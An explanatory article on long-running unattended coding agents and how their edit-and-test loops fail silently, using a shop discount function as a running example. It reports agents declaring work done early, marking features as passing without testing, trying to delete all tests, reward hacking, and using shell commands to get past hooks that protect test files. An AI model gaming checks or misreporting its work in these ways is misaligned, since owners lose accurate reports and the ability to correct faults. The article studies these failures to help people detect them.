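# Long-running unattended coding agents that test after every change: how the loop works and where it fails silently

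## Coding agents, tests and silent failures: the basic terms

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads and edits files and runs commands until it judges a programming task finished. Programmers first used language models as assistants that completed code or suggested repairs while a person watched, according to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), a paper on how to check software that agents produce. Given an instruction and a folder of code, an agent also splits the work into steps, changes the code, writes and runs tests, and repairs what fails. People now leave agents to work for hours.

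Because nobody reads each change, an unattended coding agent relies on tests to catch mistakes. It runs a test after each edit and goes on to the next edit if the test passes. This assumes that if every change passed, the system still works. That is often true, but when it isn't, the owner may end up with a faulty program even though every test passed and the agent reported that the job was complete.

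### The model, the harness and the run

UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides, divides an agent's work among three layers of software. The model chooses the next step. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, supplies the tools, applies the rules on what the agent may do, runs the commands, keeps the records and determines whether the agent continues or stops. The operating system starts the programs and changes the files. The model can only output text. When that text is a request to run the tests, the harness starts the test program, and the outcome ("2 failed, 14 passed in 3.1s", in the slides' example) becomes part of the model's next input.

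The harness makes a large difference to the result. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, kept the model fixed and reworked everything around it. The agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5, according to UT Austin. The biggest gain came from requiring the agent to run a verification step before finishing. Under the old harness, the agent reread its own code, decided it looked fine and stopped.

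Within a run, the model works only from its training and the text that the harness supplies at each step. That text includes the instruction, the files the agent has opened and the output of its commands. It has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. A run of many hours can produce more than the window holds. The harness then drops or summarises the older part, and a requirement from the first hour may be reduced to a phrase in a summary or be lost.

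Most software projects keep their history in Git, a program that stores versions of the files. A commit is one saved version, with a short message about the change. Git can show the line-by-line difference between two commits (the diff). It can also undo a commit, either by adding a new one that reverses the changes or by moving the project back to an earlier version. An agent that commits after every passed check can return to the last version that passed, but this helps only if a later bad edit is detected.

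In an unattended run, no person reviews the work between the first instruction and the final report. UT Austin's slides recommend that a person decide before any edit whether it is the right change to make, and before accepting it whether it did what it should. An unattended run skips the first decision, and whoever makes the second may have to judge hundreds of edits at once. The definition doesn't depend on how long the run lasts, so a ten-hour run is still attended if somebody reads each commit as it arrives.

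### Tests, on one small function

Suppose that a shop takes 10% off any order of 10 or more items. The function that works out the price, in the language Python, reads:

```python
def order_total(price, quantity):
    total = price * quantity
    if quantity > 10:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total
```

The third line contains a fault. The sign `>` means "more than", so the discount starts at eleven items. The line should use `>=`, which means "at least". For twelve items at a price of 5, the function correctly returns 54, down from 60 before the discount. For ten items, it returns 50 when it should return 45.

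Here are two tests for it:

```python
def test_twelve_items():
    assert order_total(5, 12) == 54

def test_ten_items():
    assert order_total(5, 10) == 45
```

The first test passes and the second fails. Programmers call a passing test green and a failing one red. If the suite (the collection of tests) contains only the first test, every result is green and the fault stays in the code.

The line that begins with `assert` is an assertion, a statement that must be true or the test fails. The test oracle is the part of a test that decides whether an observed result is correct, here the comparison with 54 or 45. Sion and April define a test suite as a finite set of pairs, each an input (or a sequence of actions) and an oracle. The definition is useful because it separates choosing an input, such as ten items, from knowing the correct answer, 45. That answer follows from the shop's rule and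 cannot come from running the function.

Both examples are unit tests, which check one small piece of a program by itself. An integration test runs several pieces together, such as the price function and the basket that counts the items. An end-to-end test uses the whole system as a customer would, in this case by opening the shop in a browser, putting ten items in the basket and reading the amount due. A start-up test, or smoke test, checks only that the program starts and responds, so the faulty shop passes it. An agent's loop can use any of these tests as its check, or only a build, the step that turns source code into a program ready to run.

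Tests often replace a real component with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. If the shop fetches its prices from a supplier's server, a mock can return "5" every time, which makes the test fast and repeatable. But the test then doesn't check whether the real server still responds.

A regression occurs when a later change breaks behaviour that used to work. If last month's version of the function had `>=`, and an edit made for another purpose changed it to `>`, buyers of ten items no longer get the discount they used to get. Programmers rerun old tests after changes largely to catch regressions.

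Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. It is easy to measure but is a weak guide to whether the tests would catch a fault. The twelve-item test alone runs every line of `order_total`, so coverage is 100% even with the fault in place. Sion and April cite a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found no strong correlation between coverage and a test suite's effectiveness once they controlled for the suite's size.

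Mutation testing measures the suite more directly. A tool plants small faults in the program, one at a time, and counts how many of the altered versions, called mutants, make a test fail. With only the twelve-item test in place, take three mutants:

- Changing 0.9 to 0.8 gives a total of 48. The test fails, as it should.
- Changing `> 10` to `> 11` still gives 54, so the mutant survives.
- Changing `>` to `>=` also gives 54 and also survives. This mutant happens to be the correct program, which means that the suite cannot tell the right shop from the wrong one.

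Once someone has corrected the function and added the ten-item test, the corresponding changes each make a test fail. A mutant with `>= 9` would still survive until a further test required nine items to cost the full 45. The extra work is worthwhile because earlier research, which Sion and April also cite, found that how well a suite detects mutants correlates with how well it detects actual faults.

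### What makes a failure silent

A silent failure is a fault or missing functionality that no check in the loop detects and the agent's report doesn't mention. In the shop example, where the only test uses an order of twelve items, the suite passes, the agent reports that the bulk discount works, and everyone who orders ten items pays 5 too much.

Crashes, failing tests and faults that the agent reports are not silent failures. If the shop's web form passes the quantity as the text "12" instead of the number 12, Python stops at the comparison in the third line and prints an error message. If the suite includes the ten-item test, the harness returns a failure that shows the wrong result, 50, beside the right one, 45, which gives the agent something to act on. If the agent ends its run with a note that orders of exactly ten get no discount, the code is still wrong, but the owner knows where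 to look.

A failure is silent if neither the checks nor the report reveals it, even if a customer with a calculator notices the 50 on the first day. A crash can also begin as a silent failure. If no check gives the function text, the tests pass and the fault goes unnoticed until a customer submits the form. The definition doesn't depend on the cause of the fault. The agent may have misread the shop's rule, overlooked the tenth item, or altered the code to get a test to pass.

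### How long agents can work

The time horizon is the usual measure of how large a job an agent can manage alone. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's probability of success for a task of any length. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which that probability is one half. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the 50% horizon and *b* the steepness of the curve, the probability of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

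METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A later revision of the paper puts OpenAI's o3, which METR added to its chart in April 2025, at about 110 minutes, and says the measure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It has since been doubling roughly every four months. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its value as "at least 16 hours". METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using at the time.

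*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the revised chart that METR published on 20 November 2026. The revision adds tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR had them design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, whose chart Naam discusses in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a higher figure of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models. Todd extrapolated this figure from Anthropic's internal index of model capability rather than measuring it on timed tasks.

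All these hours are hours of human work. METR says the horizon is not the length of time an agent can act by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a 16-hour task may take an agent a few hours. Runs can also last far longer than the horizon, well past the point where the agent's chance of success drops below one half. Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours, building an entire workplace chat application. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart that December, had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, according to Metavert.

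An agent's predicted chance of failure at its horizon is one half, so it is a misreading, and the other common one, to treat the horizon as the length of task the agent can do dependably. For 80% success the tasks must be much shorter, about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview by Naam's reading of METR's chart. If the model's 50% and 80% horizons are exactly 16 and 4 hours, the curve above has a steepness of 1 and reaches 99% only for tasks of about ten minutes. This figure is only illustrative, because METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Failures are also spread unevenly across tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

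The individual values are also rough. METR estimates a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for the systems as the time people need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

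Figures from everyday work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, estimates that agents inside the company independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rate was 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data, after his own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and on tasks of about nine minutes at Google. Part of the gap between these figures and METR's 4 hours arises because METR times people who are new to the project, and someone who already knows the code would need less time for the same job.

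Part of it may come from what counts as success. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear criteria that a program can score, and its staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended work. Even so, METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when the scoring is holistic, judging the overall quality of the work, rather than algorithmic.

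## How the edit-and-test loop works

With a list of features to build, an agent's cycle of editing and testing looks roughly like this:

```
repeat
    read the progress notes, the feature list and the recent commits
    run the start-up test
    if it is red, repair the program before doing anything else

    choose one unfinished feature
    repeat
        edit the code
        run the check
    until the check is green, or the agent gives up on the feature

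    if the check is green, commit and mark the feature as done
    otherwise, go back to the last commit

    update the progress notes
until every feature is done, or the time or money runs out
```

### One cycle in order

The agent starts by reading because a new session has no memory of earlier ones. walkinglabs' *AGENTS.md*, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, gives a typical order. The agent confirms which folder it is in, reads the progress file, picks the most important unfinished feature, looks at the last five commits and runs a script that prepares the program. Before it writes any code, it runs a start-up or end-to-end test. If that test fails, it has to fix the program first.

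Suppose the agent is working on the shop from the previous section and chooses to add gift messages. It adds a box to the order form, a column to the database and a line to the packing slip, then runs the tests. If a test fails, the harness returns the error message and the agent edits the code again. If several repairs fail, the agent can go back to the last commit and write down what it tried.

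When the agent reverts a failed change, Git restores only the files it tracks. If the change also added a database column, that column stays unless the agent removes it separately, so the next attempt may start from a state slightly different from the one that passed the tests.

If the tests pass, the agent commits the change, marks the feature as done and updates the notes. Working on one feature at a time makes failures easier to diagnose. If the agent has made only one small change since the tests last passed, the fault is probably in that change, whereas after nine changes it could be in any of them or in how they combine.

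A full run takes many cycles. According to the instructions for *autonomous coding*, a package that runs such a loop, each coding session takes an estimated 5 to 15 minutes, and the run starts from a list of 200 features. If every session finished one feature, the whole list would take about 17 to 50 hours.

### Anthropic's design of November 2025

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) explains why the cycle is structured this way. The company ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop across many context windows with only a brief instruction, such as building a copy of its chat site, claude.ai. The agent did not produce a professional-quality application.

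The agent often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through, leaving a half-built feature with no notes. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much already worked and declare the job finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them end to end. For instance, they might rely on unit tests while the user interface was failing, according to a third-party summary also called *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*.

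Anthropic's remedy was to give the first session a different job from all the others. An initialiser agent writes no features. It prepares a script that starts the program, a progress file, a first Git commit and a long list of what the finished application must do. For the copy of claude.ai, the list had more than 200 entries. An entry in the same format for the shop would read:

```json
{
  "category": "functional",
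  "description": "A customer can add a gift message to an order",
  "steps": [
    "Put an item in the basket and go to the checkout",
    "Type a message in the gift box and place the order",
    "Open the order and check that it shows the message"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Every feature's entry starts with `passes` set to false. A session that finds 60 features marked true and 140 marked false has a reason to keep working, even if the application looks finished. The coding sessions take the features one at a time. Each session must leave the program in what Anthropic calls a clean state: no major bugs, orderly and documented code, and no unrelated mess for the next session to clean up before it starts.

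The steps in each entry describe what a user would do, which pushes the agent towards testing in a browser rather than relying on unit tests. But the agent fills in the `passes` field itself, and can set it to true without having followed the steps. Anthropic's team chose JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than an ordinary text document, according to an account of a 2026 talk published by AI Engineer (2026), but the format can't prevent a destructive edit.

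Anthropic's evidence for all this is its engineers' accounts of how runs with their own models went wrong and what helped, rather than a controlled comparison. In March 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that applications built with its earlier harnesses often looked impressive but had real bugs when someone tried to use them. Its next design added a separate agent to test the work.

### Getting past the context limit

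The list and the notes matter most when a run fills the context window. The harness can then use either compaction or a context reset. In compaction, a model summarises the earlier part of the conversation and the same session continues from the shortened version. In a context reset, the harness ends the session and starts a new one with an empty window, so the only record of earlier work is in the handoff file, the code and the Git history.

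Compaction loses whatever the summary leaves out. Suppose the shop's owner wrote at the start that the bulk discount must never apply to gift cards. Five hours later the summary may read "bulk discount implemented, tests pass", which is true but omits the exception. If the agent later rewrites the price function, its context no longer contains the rule about gift cards. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*, part of the manual for its coding tool Claude Code, warns that compaction can lose important details and shows how to reinsert fixed text after every summary. That works for rules the owner knew in advance would matter.

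A reset loses everything the agent did not write down in the previous session, which often includes the reasons for its decisions. If the agent gave up on a payment library because the library rounds amounts incorrectly, but noted only "switched payment library", it may switch back in the next session. False statements in the notes also carry over. An agent that reads "checkout finished and tested" has little reason to test the checkout again. However, a handoff file is easier to inspect than a compacted summary. The owner can open the file and correct it, and Git keeps its earlier versions if the agent commits it with the code.

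The better method has depended on the model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work early when it estimated that it was near its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, because the same session continued. Resets did, but they made the harness more complicated, gave the model more text to process and lengthened runs. With Claude Opus 4.5 the behaviour largely disappeared, and in its March 2026 design Anthropic dropped the resets and ran one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes more generally that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these go out of date as models improve.

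A requirement written as a test survives both methods because the test file stays on disk. The test still fails when the code breaks the requirement, even if the agent's context no longer includes the reason for it. The gift-card rule is at risk only because it was stated in a conversation and not written as a test.

### Deciding when the run is over

Agents tend to decide too early that their work is done, so Claude Code lets the owner have something other than the agent decide when to stop.

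One way to ensure that the tests run is a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in a session, whatever the model does. A Stop hook runs each time the agent finishes responding. If the hook blocks the agent from stopping, the agent receives the reason and keeps working. The hook can be a script that runs the tests, a question that a model answers from the text it receives, or a second agent that opens files and runs commands before it answers. Anthropic calls this last kind experimental and recommends scripts for serious use.

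The script version can fail if the script returns the wrong exit code, the number every program returns when it ends. A test program usually returns 0 if all tests pass and 1 if some fail, as it did in the UT Austin example, where two tests failed. Claude Code blocks an action when a hook returns 2, but on most events it treats a 1 as a malfunction of the hook and lets the action go ahead, unless the owner has changed that setting. A Stop hook that only runs the tests can therefore let the agent finish while tests are failing, so the script has to turn the 1 into a 2. Claude Code shows a notice that the hook failed, but nobody is there to read it in an unattended run.

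A Stop hook also can't keep an agent working indefinitely. Claude Code overrides the hook after it has blocked the agent from stopping eight times in a row with no tool use in between. To avoid endless loops, Anthropic advises that the hook's script check whether it has already sent the agent back once and, if so, let it stop. A script that follows this advice exactly sends the agent back once, then lets it stop whatever state the program is in.

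The other way is to set a goal condition. The owner types `/goal` followed by a sentence such as "all tests in test/auth pass", and the agent starts working. After each turn, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation so far and decides whether the agent has met the condition, has not met it yet, or never can. If the agent has not met it yet, it continues, using the model's reason as guidance. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, this evaluator runs no commands and reads no files, so it can judge only what is already in the conversation.

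This is enough if the agent runs the tests last. But if it edits another file after the tests pass and then announces that it has finished, the conversation still contains a genuine report of passing tests, and the evaluator cannot detect whether the last edit broke something. Anthropic recommends a condition with a measurable end state, a stated way of proving it, and any constraints that must hold along the way, such as "no other test file is modified". The owner can also add a limit, such as 20 turns. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends an explicit cap on the number of attempts.

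Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a command of the same name. In *Follow a goal*, OpenAI asks the owner to name one objective, one stopping condition and the commands that prove progress, and to have Codex work in checkpoints and keep a short log. Codex stops when it is confident it has reached the condition, and OpenAI suggests treating the run as a background task that needs no monitoring. How well that works depends on the condition. OpenAI's example for moving a program to a new system is fairly strict, requiring that the new version pass its tests and that the owner can still switch back to the old one.

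### Three ways to arrange the attempts

Hooks and goals determine when the agent stops. An outer loop, the program that starts one attempt after another, also has to select which version of the code the next attempt builds on and which version the owner gets at the end.

The simplest arrangement always continues from the latest version. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley introduced it in mid-2025 as the "Ralph Wiggum" loop, after the relentlessly optimistic character in *The Simpsons*. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What is loop engineering* treats it as the origin of the current fashion for designing loops instead of writing prompts. The whole program fits on one line, which *Ralph Wiggum Loop* gives as:

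```bash
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The Ralph Wiggum loop is a line of code that sends the same written instruction to one fresh session after another until somebody stops it. Each session sees the files and commits left by earlier ones. *The Ralph Wiggum Loop from First Principles* describes a version in which each session loads the specification, takes the highest-priority task, completes it, runs the tests, commits and ends. On his own site, Huntley describes the method as brute force that feeds errors back into simple prompts. The line of code doesn't compare or reject changes. Any selection happens inside the sessions, so the loop favours changes that pass whatever tests the instruction tells the agent to run. Anthropic's coding sessions also run one after another, with a more careful handoff between them.

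Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, has an agent try to improve the code that trains a small language model. According to *Karpathy's Autoresearch*, an online lesson, the agent edits one file, commits the change and trains the model for five minutes. It then checks a single number that measures how well the model predicts text it did not train on. The agent keeps the change if the number has improved and otherwise uses Git to return to the last version it kept. If a run crashes, the agent makes a quick repair or logs the crash. According to Fortune (2026), Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran Autoresearch overnight and reported 37 experiments and a 19% gain in performance.

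A loop that keeps the best score keeps lucky results along with real gains, even if the agent isn't allowed to edit the file that does the measuring. The lesson's conclusion that this restriction prevents gaming is too strong, because a score can improve through luck as well as through a changed measurement. If 37 changes made no real difference and the score only varied from run to run, the best of the 37 would still look about two standard deviations better than average.

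AIDE, another program for machine-learning tasks, doesn't confine itself to a single line of versions. It keeps every attempt in a tree. *AIDE* (2025) writes the procedure as a loop over *n* = 1 to *N*:

1. Propose a new solution *s*ₙ = *f*(*s*, Σ(*T*ₙ₋₁)). Here *s* is the solution to build on, Σ(*T*ₙ₋₁) is a summary of the tree so far, and *f* is the language model.
2. Run it and record its score, *v*ₙ = *h*(*s*ₙ).
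3. Add the solution and its score to the tree, with a link from *s*.
4. Choose the next solution to build on, *s* = π(*T*ₙ), where π is a fixed rule.

AIDE's rule allows it to write a new draft, improve a working solution or repair a broken one. To choose a solution to repair, AIDE picks at random from the broken ones at the ends of the branches, within a set depth, according to *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025). Each run in that paper made 30 attempts, which grew from several separate drafts. After *N* rounds, AIDE returns the solution with the highest *h*.

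The same notation describes the other two loops. In Huntley's loop, both π and the run always return the latest version. In Karpathy's loop, π returns the best version so far.

| Loop | The next attempt builds on | The owner gets | The loop selects for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ralph | the latest version | the latest version | getting past the tests that the instruction requires |
| Autoresearch | the best version so far | the best version so far | improvement on one score, step by step |
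| AIDE | a recorded version, or nothing (a fresh draft) | the best version in the tree | the highest score among many different attempts |

Autoresearch, AIDE and Ralph differ in how they handle a thorough rewrite that crashes at first but would be excellent after two more repairs. Autoresearch allows a quick fix and then discards the rewrite. AIDE keeps it in the tree, where a later round may return to it. Ralph continues from it, because the next session starts with the broken code. If the rewrite turns out to be unworkable, only Ralph stays stuck with it, unless an agent decides to revert it.

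A single score suits machine learning better than it suits a shop's software. Suppose a loop scores each version by the number of tests it passes, and a change makes two failing tests pass but breaks the one for refunds. The score rises by one, so a loop that keeps the highest-scoring version keeps the change, and the shop can no longer refund its customers. To prevent this, the loop has to reject any change that makes a passing test fail, even if the total rises. The section on code written to satisfy visible tests covers how much the choice of outer loop affects results in practice.

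### The inference behind the loop

When an unattended run ends on green, the owner concludes that the program works. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. The system did what it should at the start.
2. Every change was checked, and failing changes were repaired or undone.
3. The check fails whenever required behaviour is missing or lost.
4. The check and the list of required behaviour were not weakened during the run.

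Therefore the system does what it should at the end.

If the program worked at the start, and no change could remove anything required without failing a check, then the program still works after every change as long as the checks keep passing. This argument is valid, but its premises can be false even when every check passes.

Premise 1 is needed because real test suites miss some behaviour, and the owner's main reason to think that behaviour works is that it worked before. If the check failed whenever anything was missing, the premise would be unnecessary, because a broken program would fail the first check and the agent would have to fix it.

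Testing after every change can miss a fault that was already there when the session began. Suppose one session runs out of context halfway through rewriting the shop's basket, after committing part of the rewrite. The shop's other tests still pass because they use a mock in place of the real basket. The next session skips the start-up test, adds wish lists, writes tests for them, gets a green result and commits. The ten sessions after it also skip the start-up test and commit changes that pass their tests. Customers can't buy anything during this time, and undoing the latest change doesn't help, because every commit since the rewrite contains the same broken basket.

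A test at the start of the session would have exposed the problem if it had added something to the basket, but one that only loaded the front page would have passed. This is why walkinglabs instructs the agent to repair a failing program before building on it.

Testing after every change doesn't help much if some tests already fail and the agent only aims to add no new failures. A basket test fails whether the basket has one fault or five, so further damage causes no new failure. The agent may reasonably leave the old failure for someone else to fix, and the test then can't catch new faults.

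Premise 2 depends on what triggers the tests. An owner can attach a hook that runs them each time the agent uses its file-editing tools. But agents can also change files with shell commands, the typed commands that run other programs, and Anthropic warns that these changes don't trigger a hook on the editing tools. Anthropic suggests adding a hook that checks for changed files at the end of each turn. The premise also fails if the agent runs only the tests for the file it just edited, since a change to the price function can break the packing slip.

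New features need new tests because existing tests check only the behaviour they were written for. Suppose an agent working on an online shop adds a box where customers can type a gift message, but the program never saves what they type. The shop's tests all passed before the change, and they still pass because none of them involves a gift message. They can show that old behaviour survived the change, but not that the new feature works.

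The agent should write a test for the feature and run it before editing the program. The test should fail, because the feature doesn't exist yet. If it passes, it isn't testing the feature. If it fails at first and passes after the edit, the agent has some evidence that the edit worked as intended. Telling the agent to write tests for everything new is not enough. In *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes doing this and ending up with 154 tests, none of which covered the central function of his site.

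Premise 4 is needed because the agent usually has permission to edit the tests and the feature list as well as the program. Deleting a failing test makes the suite pass just as fixing the code does, and the agent in *That time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026) tried to delete every test. An owner can use a hook to block the editing tools from changing the test files, but the agent can get around the hook with a shell command. An owner can also set a goal condition that forbids changes to the tests, but the evaluator reads only the conversation, so it can enforce the condition only if the agent displays a list of the files it changed.

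## Tests that pass without checking the right behaviour

Premise 3 holds that the check fails whenever required behaviour is missing or lost. It can be false even if nobody, person or agent, has tried to cheat. Take the shop's price function, still uncorrected, so that ten items cost 50 instead of 45. An agent could leave it with this suite:

```python
# Never tries ten items
def test_three_items():
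    assert order_total(5, 3) == 15

def test_twelve_items():
    assert order_total(5, 12) == 54

# Tries ten items but accepts almost any answer
def test_ten_items_has_a_total():
    assert order_total(5, 10) > 0

# Replaces the faulty function with a mock
def test_checkout_with_ten_items():
    with patch("shop.order_total", return_value=45):
        assert checkout(5, 10) == 45

# Expects the answer that the faulty code gives
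def test_ten_items():
    assert order_total(5, 10) == 50

# Expects the right answer but never runs
def check_ten_items():
    assert order_total(5, 10) == 45
```

Pytest, the usual test runner for Python, reports five passes and no failures. Each comment marks a different way a passing result can miss the fault.

### Behaviour that no test exercises

The twelve-item test alone gave full line coverage. Adding the three-item test means the suite takes both sides of the function's `if`. This brings branch coverage, a stricter measure that counts the outcomes of each decision, to 100% as well. Both tests still miss the fault because it appears only with exactly ten items.

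Tests written by language models tend to leave the same kinds of gap. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models write 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions, using four prompting methods. Among the tests that ran, coverage averaged above 93% for true-or-false inputs but was 34.8% for missing (null) values, 38.8% for empty values and 23.8% for negative values. The tests did worse still at detecting changes to error-handling code. They scored 0.100 on a scale from 0 to 1 for catch blocks, which run when something has gone wrong. The same gaps appeared in a set of 700 simple functions, though they were smaller.

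Without a test for negative quantities, the shop could lose money. `order_total(5, -2)` returns -10, so the shop would owe 10 to a customer who enters a quantity of -2.

The models in this experiment received single functions without the rest of the project, whereas an agent can look up how the rest of the program uses a function. On the other hand, Shi and colleagues derived their list of things to test from the code. A list made this way can't include a requirement that the code omits, such as saving the gift message in the earlier example.

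Gaps can also open in a suite that used to be adequate. Suppose the shop raises its discount threshold from 10 items to 20. A test that expects a discount on 10 items fails, and the agent updates it. A test that expects full price for 9 items still passes. It used to check the largest order without a discount, but that is now 19 items, and no test covers it.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such tests stale in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* and include them in a benchmark of test maintenance. In one task, a 12-line change to the Java library jsoup required updates to five tests in three files. The agents in their case study all repaired the three tests that the change broke. Codex also tried to write a new test, then stopped when every test passed and coverage was adequate. It had found the affected tests by running the suite and looking at the failures, which can't identify stale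 tests because they still pass.

### Weak or missing assertions

The assertion `order_total(5, 10) > 0` passes if the function returns 50, 45 or any other positive number, so it misses nearly every wrong total. The test still adds as much to coverage as one that checks the exact total.

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, contains a more realistic example. The task was to write tests for a function in paperless-ngx, a document manager, that applies a user's rules to incoming mail. The benchmark then replaced the function's body with `return 0` to see whether the tests would fail. GPT-5.4 had chosen a scenario in which the mailbox held only messages that the program had already seen. Its tests asserted that the result was 0, that the program had made no calls and that two messages remained in the mailbox. A function that does nothing also meets these conditions, so the tests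 still passed. The reference tests failed because they used scenarios in which the function has to change something, such as deleting two of the three messages in a mailbox.

*SWE Atlas* reports that the best models repeatedly wrote tests that ran a comprehensive set of scenarios but made weak assertions. The models also rarely tested what a function should not do or what it should leave unchanged.

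*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents in 2,807 public repositories. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a project can review and merge into its main code. The researchers combined everything a pull request added to one test file into a single patch, giving 86,156 patches, and searched each for signs of a test oracle. A patch counted as strong if it compared a value with an expected one, or checked for a particular error, content or type. It counted as weak if it had no assertions, or if it checked only that a value existed, that a condition was true, that the program called a mock, or that the output matched a stored copy. By this standard, 80.2% of the patches were weak.

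That figure comes from a search of added lines only, so a patch that adds an import to a test file that already has thorough assertions counts as weak. In newly created files, where the patch is the whole file, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex also supplied 65% of the pull requests, so the total mostly describes Codex between December 2024 and July 2025. There is no human group to compare it with.

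Patches had strong assertions in 18.2% of cases when the agent was building a feature, compared with 25.6% when it was fixing a bug. An unattended run that works through a feature list mostly involves building features, so the lower figure may be more useful for planning one.

A strong patch can still be wrong because, as Banik and colleagues point out, an equality check may check the wrong property. In the shop's suite, `assert order_total(5, 10) == 50` would count as strong.

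### Mocks that hide the broken part

The checkout test in the example never calls the real price function. The mock supplies 45, the checkout passes it on, and the test confirms that 45 came out. The test would still pass if somebody replaced the price function's body with `return 0`. But someone skimming the suite sees ten items next to the right price and may conclude that the discount rule has a test.

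Coding agents add mocks more often than other contributors do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, analysed over 1.2 million commits from 2025, including 48,563 by agents, in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. They counted a commit as adding a mock if it introduced a name containing a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake" into a test file. They checked 100 of these commits by hand and confirmed that 94 added mocks. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. Agents also changed tests more often, in 23% of their commits compared with 13% of other commits.

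More mocks don't necessarily mean worse tests. An agent in a sandbox can't reach the shop's bank or supplier, so a mock may be the only way to test the code that deals with them. In an earlier study by Spadini and colleagues, developers introduced 83% of tests with mocks because the real component was hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable. Hora and Robbes didn't measure whether the mocks hid any faults.

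A justified mock can still be inaccurate, a problem that *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines. Its opening example, which would fit the shop well, is a payment function that may try to charge a card up to three times but should retry only if the bank's server times out. The test uses a mock bank that times out on the first call and approves the second. Correct code stops after the approval, but a faulty version stays in the loop and calls the bank a third time. Both versions report that the payment succeeded, so a test that checks only the result misses the fault, and a real customer could pay twice. To catch it, the test must also assert that the program called the bank exactly twice.

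Ning and colleagues built a benchmark of 165 tasks from Java and Python projects. They removed the mocks, their preset responses and the assertions about calls from working test suites, then had six models and three coding agents fill the gaps. The agents' Java tests ran successfully far more often than the tests written by models alone. But the agents' mocks were no closer to the reference behaviour overall, and no better at exposing faulty calls. With more time, the agents produced somewhat more tests that ran, but their mocks were no more accurate.

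The feedback an agent gets probably explains this. If a mock lacks a method that the program calls, the test runner reports an error and the agent corrects it. But no error appears when the mock approves a payment that the real bank would refuse, because nothing in the loop compares the mock with the bank.

### Expected values copied from faulty code

An agent can easily end up writing the test that expects 50 for ten items. It may write the function, run it to see what it returns, and copy the result into an assertion. Or it may write the correct assertion first, see the test fail, and decide that the test needs fixing.

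Adding this test raises the mutation score from one in three to two in three. Of the three mutants in the first section, the twelve-item test detected only the one that changed 0.9 to 0.8. The mutant that changes `>` to `>=` is the correct program, but the new test rejects it because it returns 45. A high mutation score means that the tests detect changes to the program's present behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is right. This also limits the mutation-guided hardening described in the section on independent checks.

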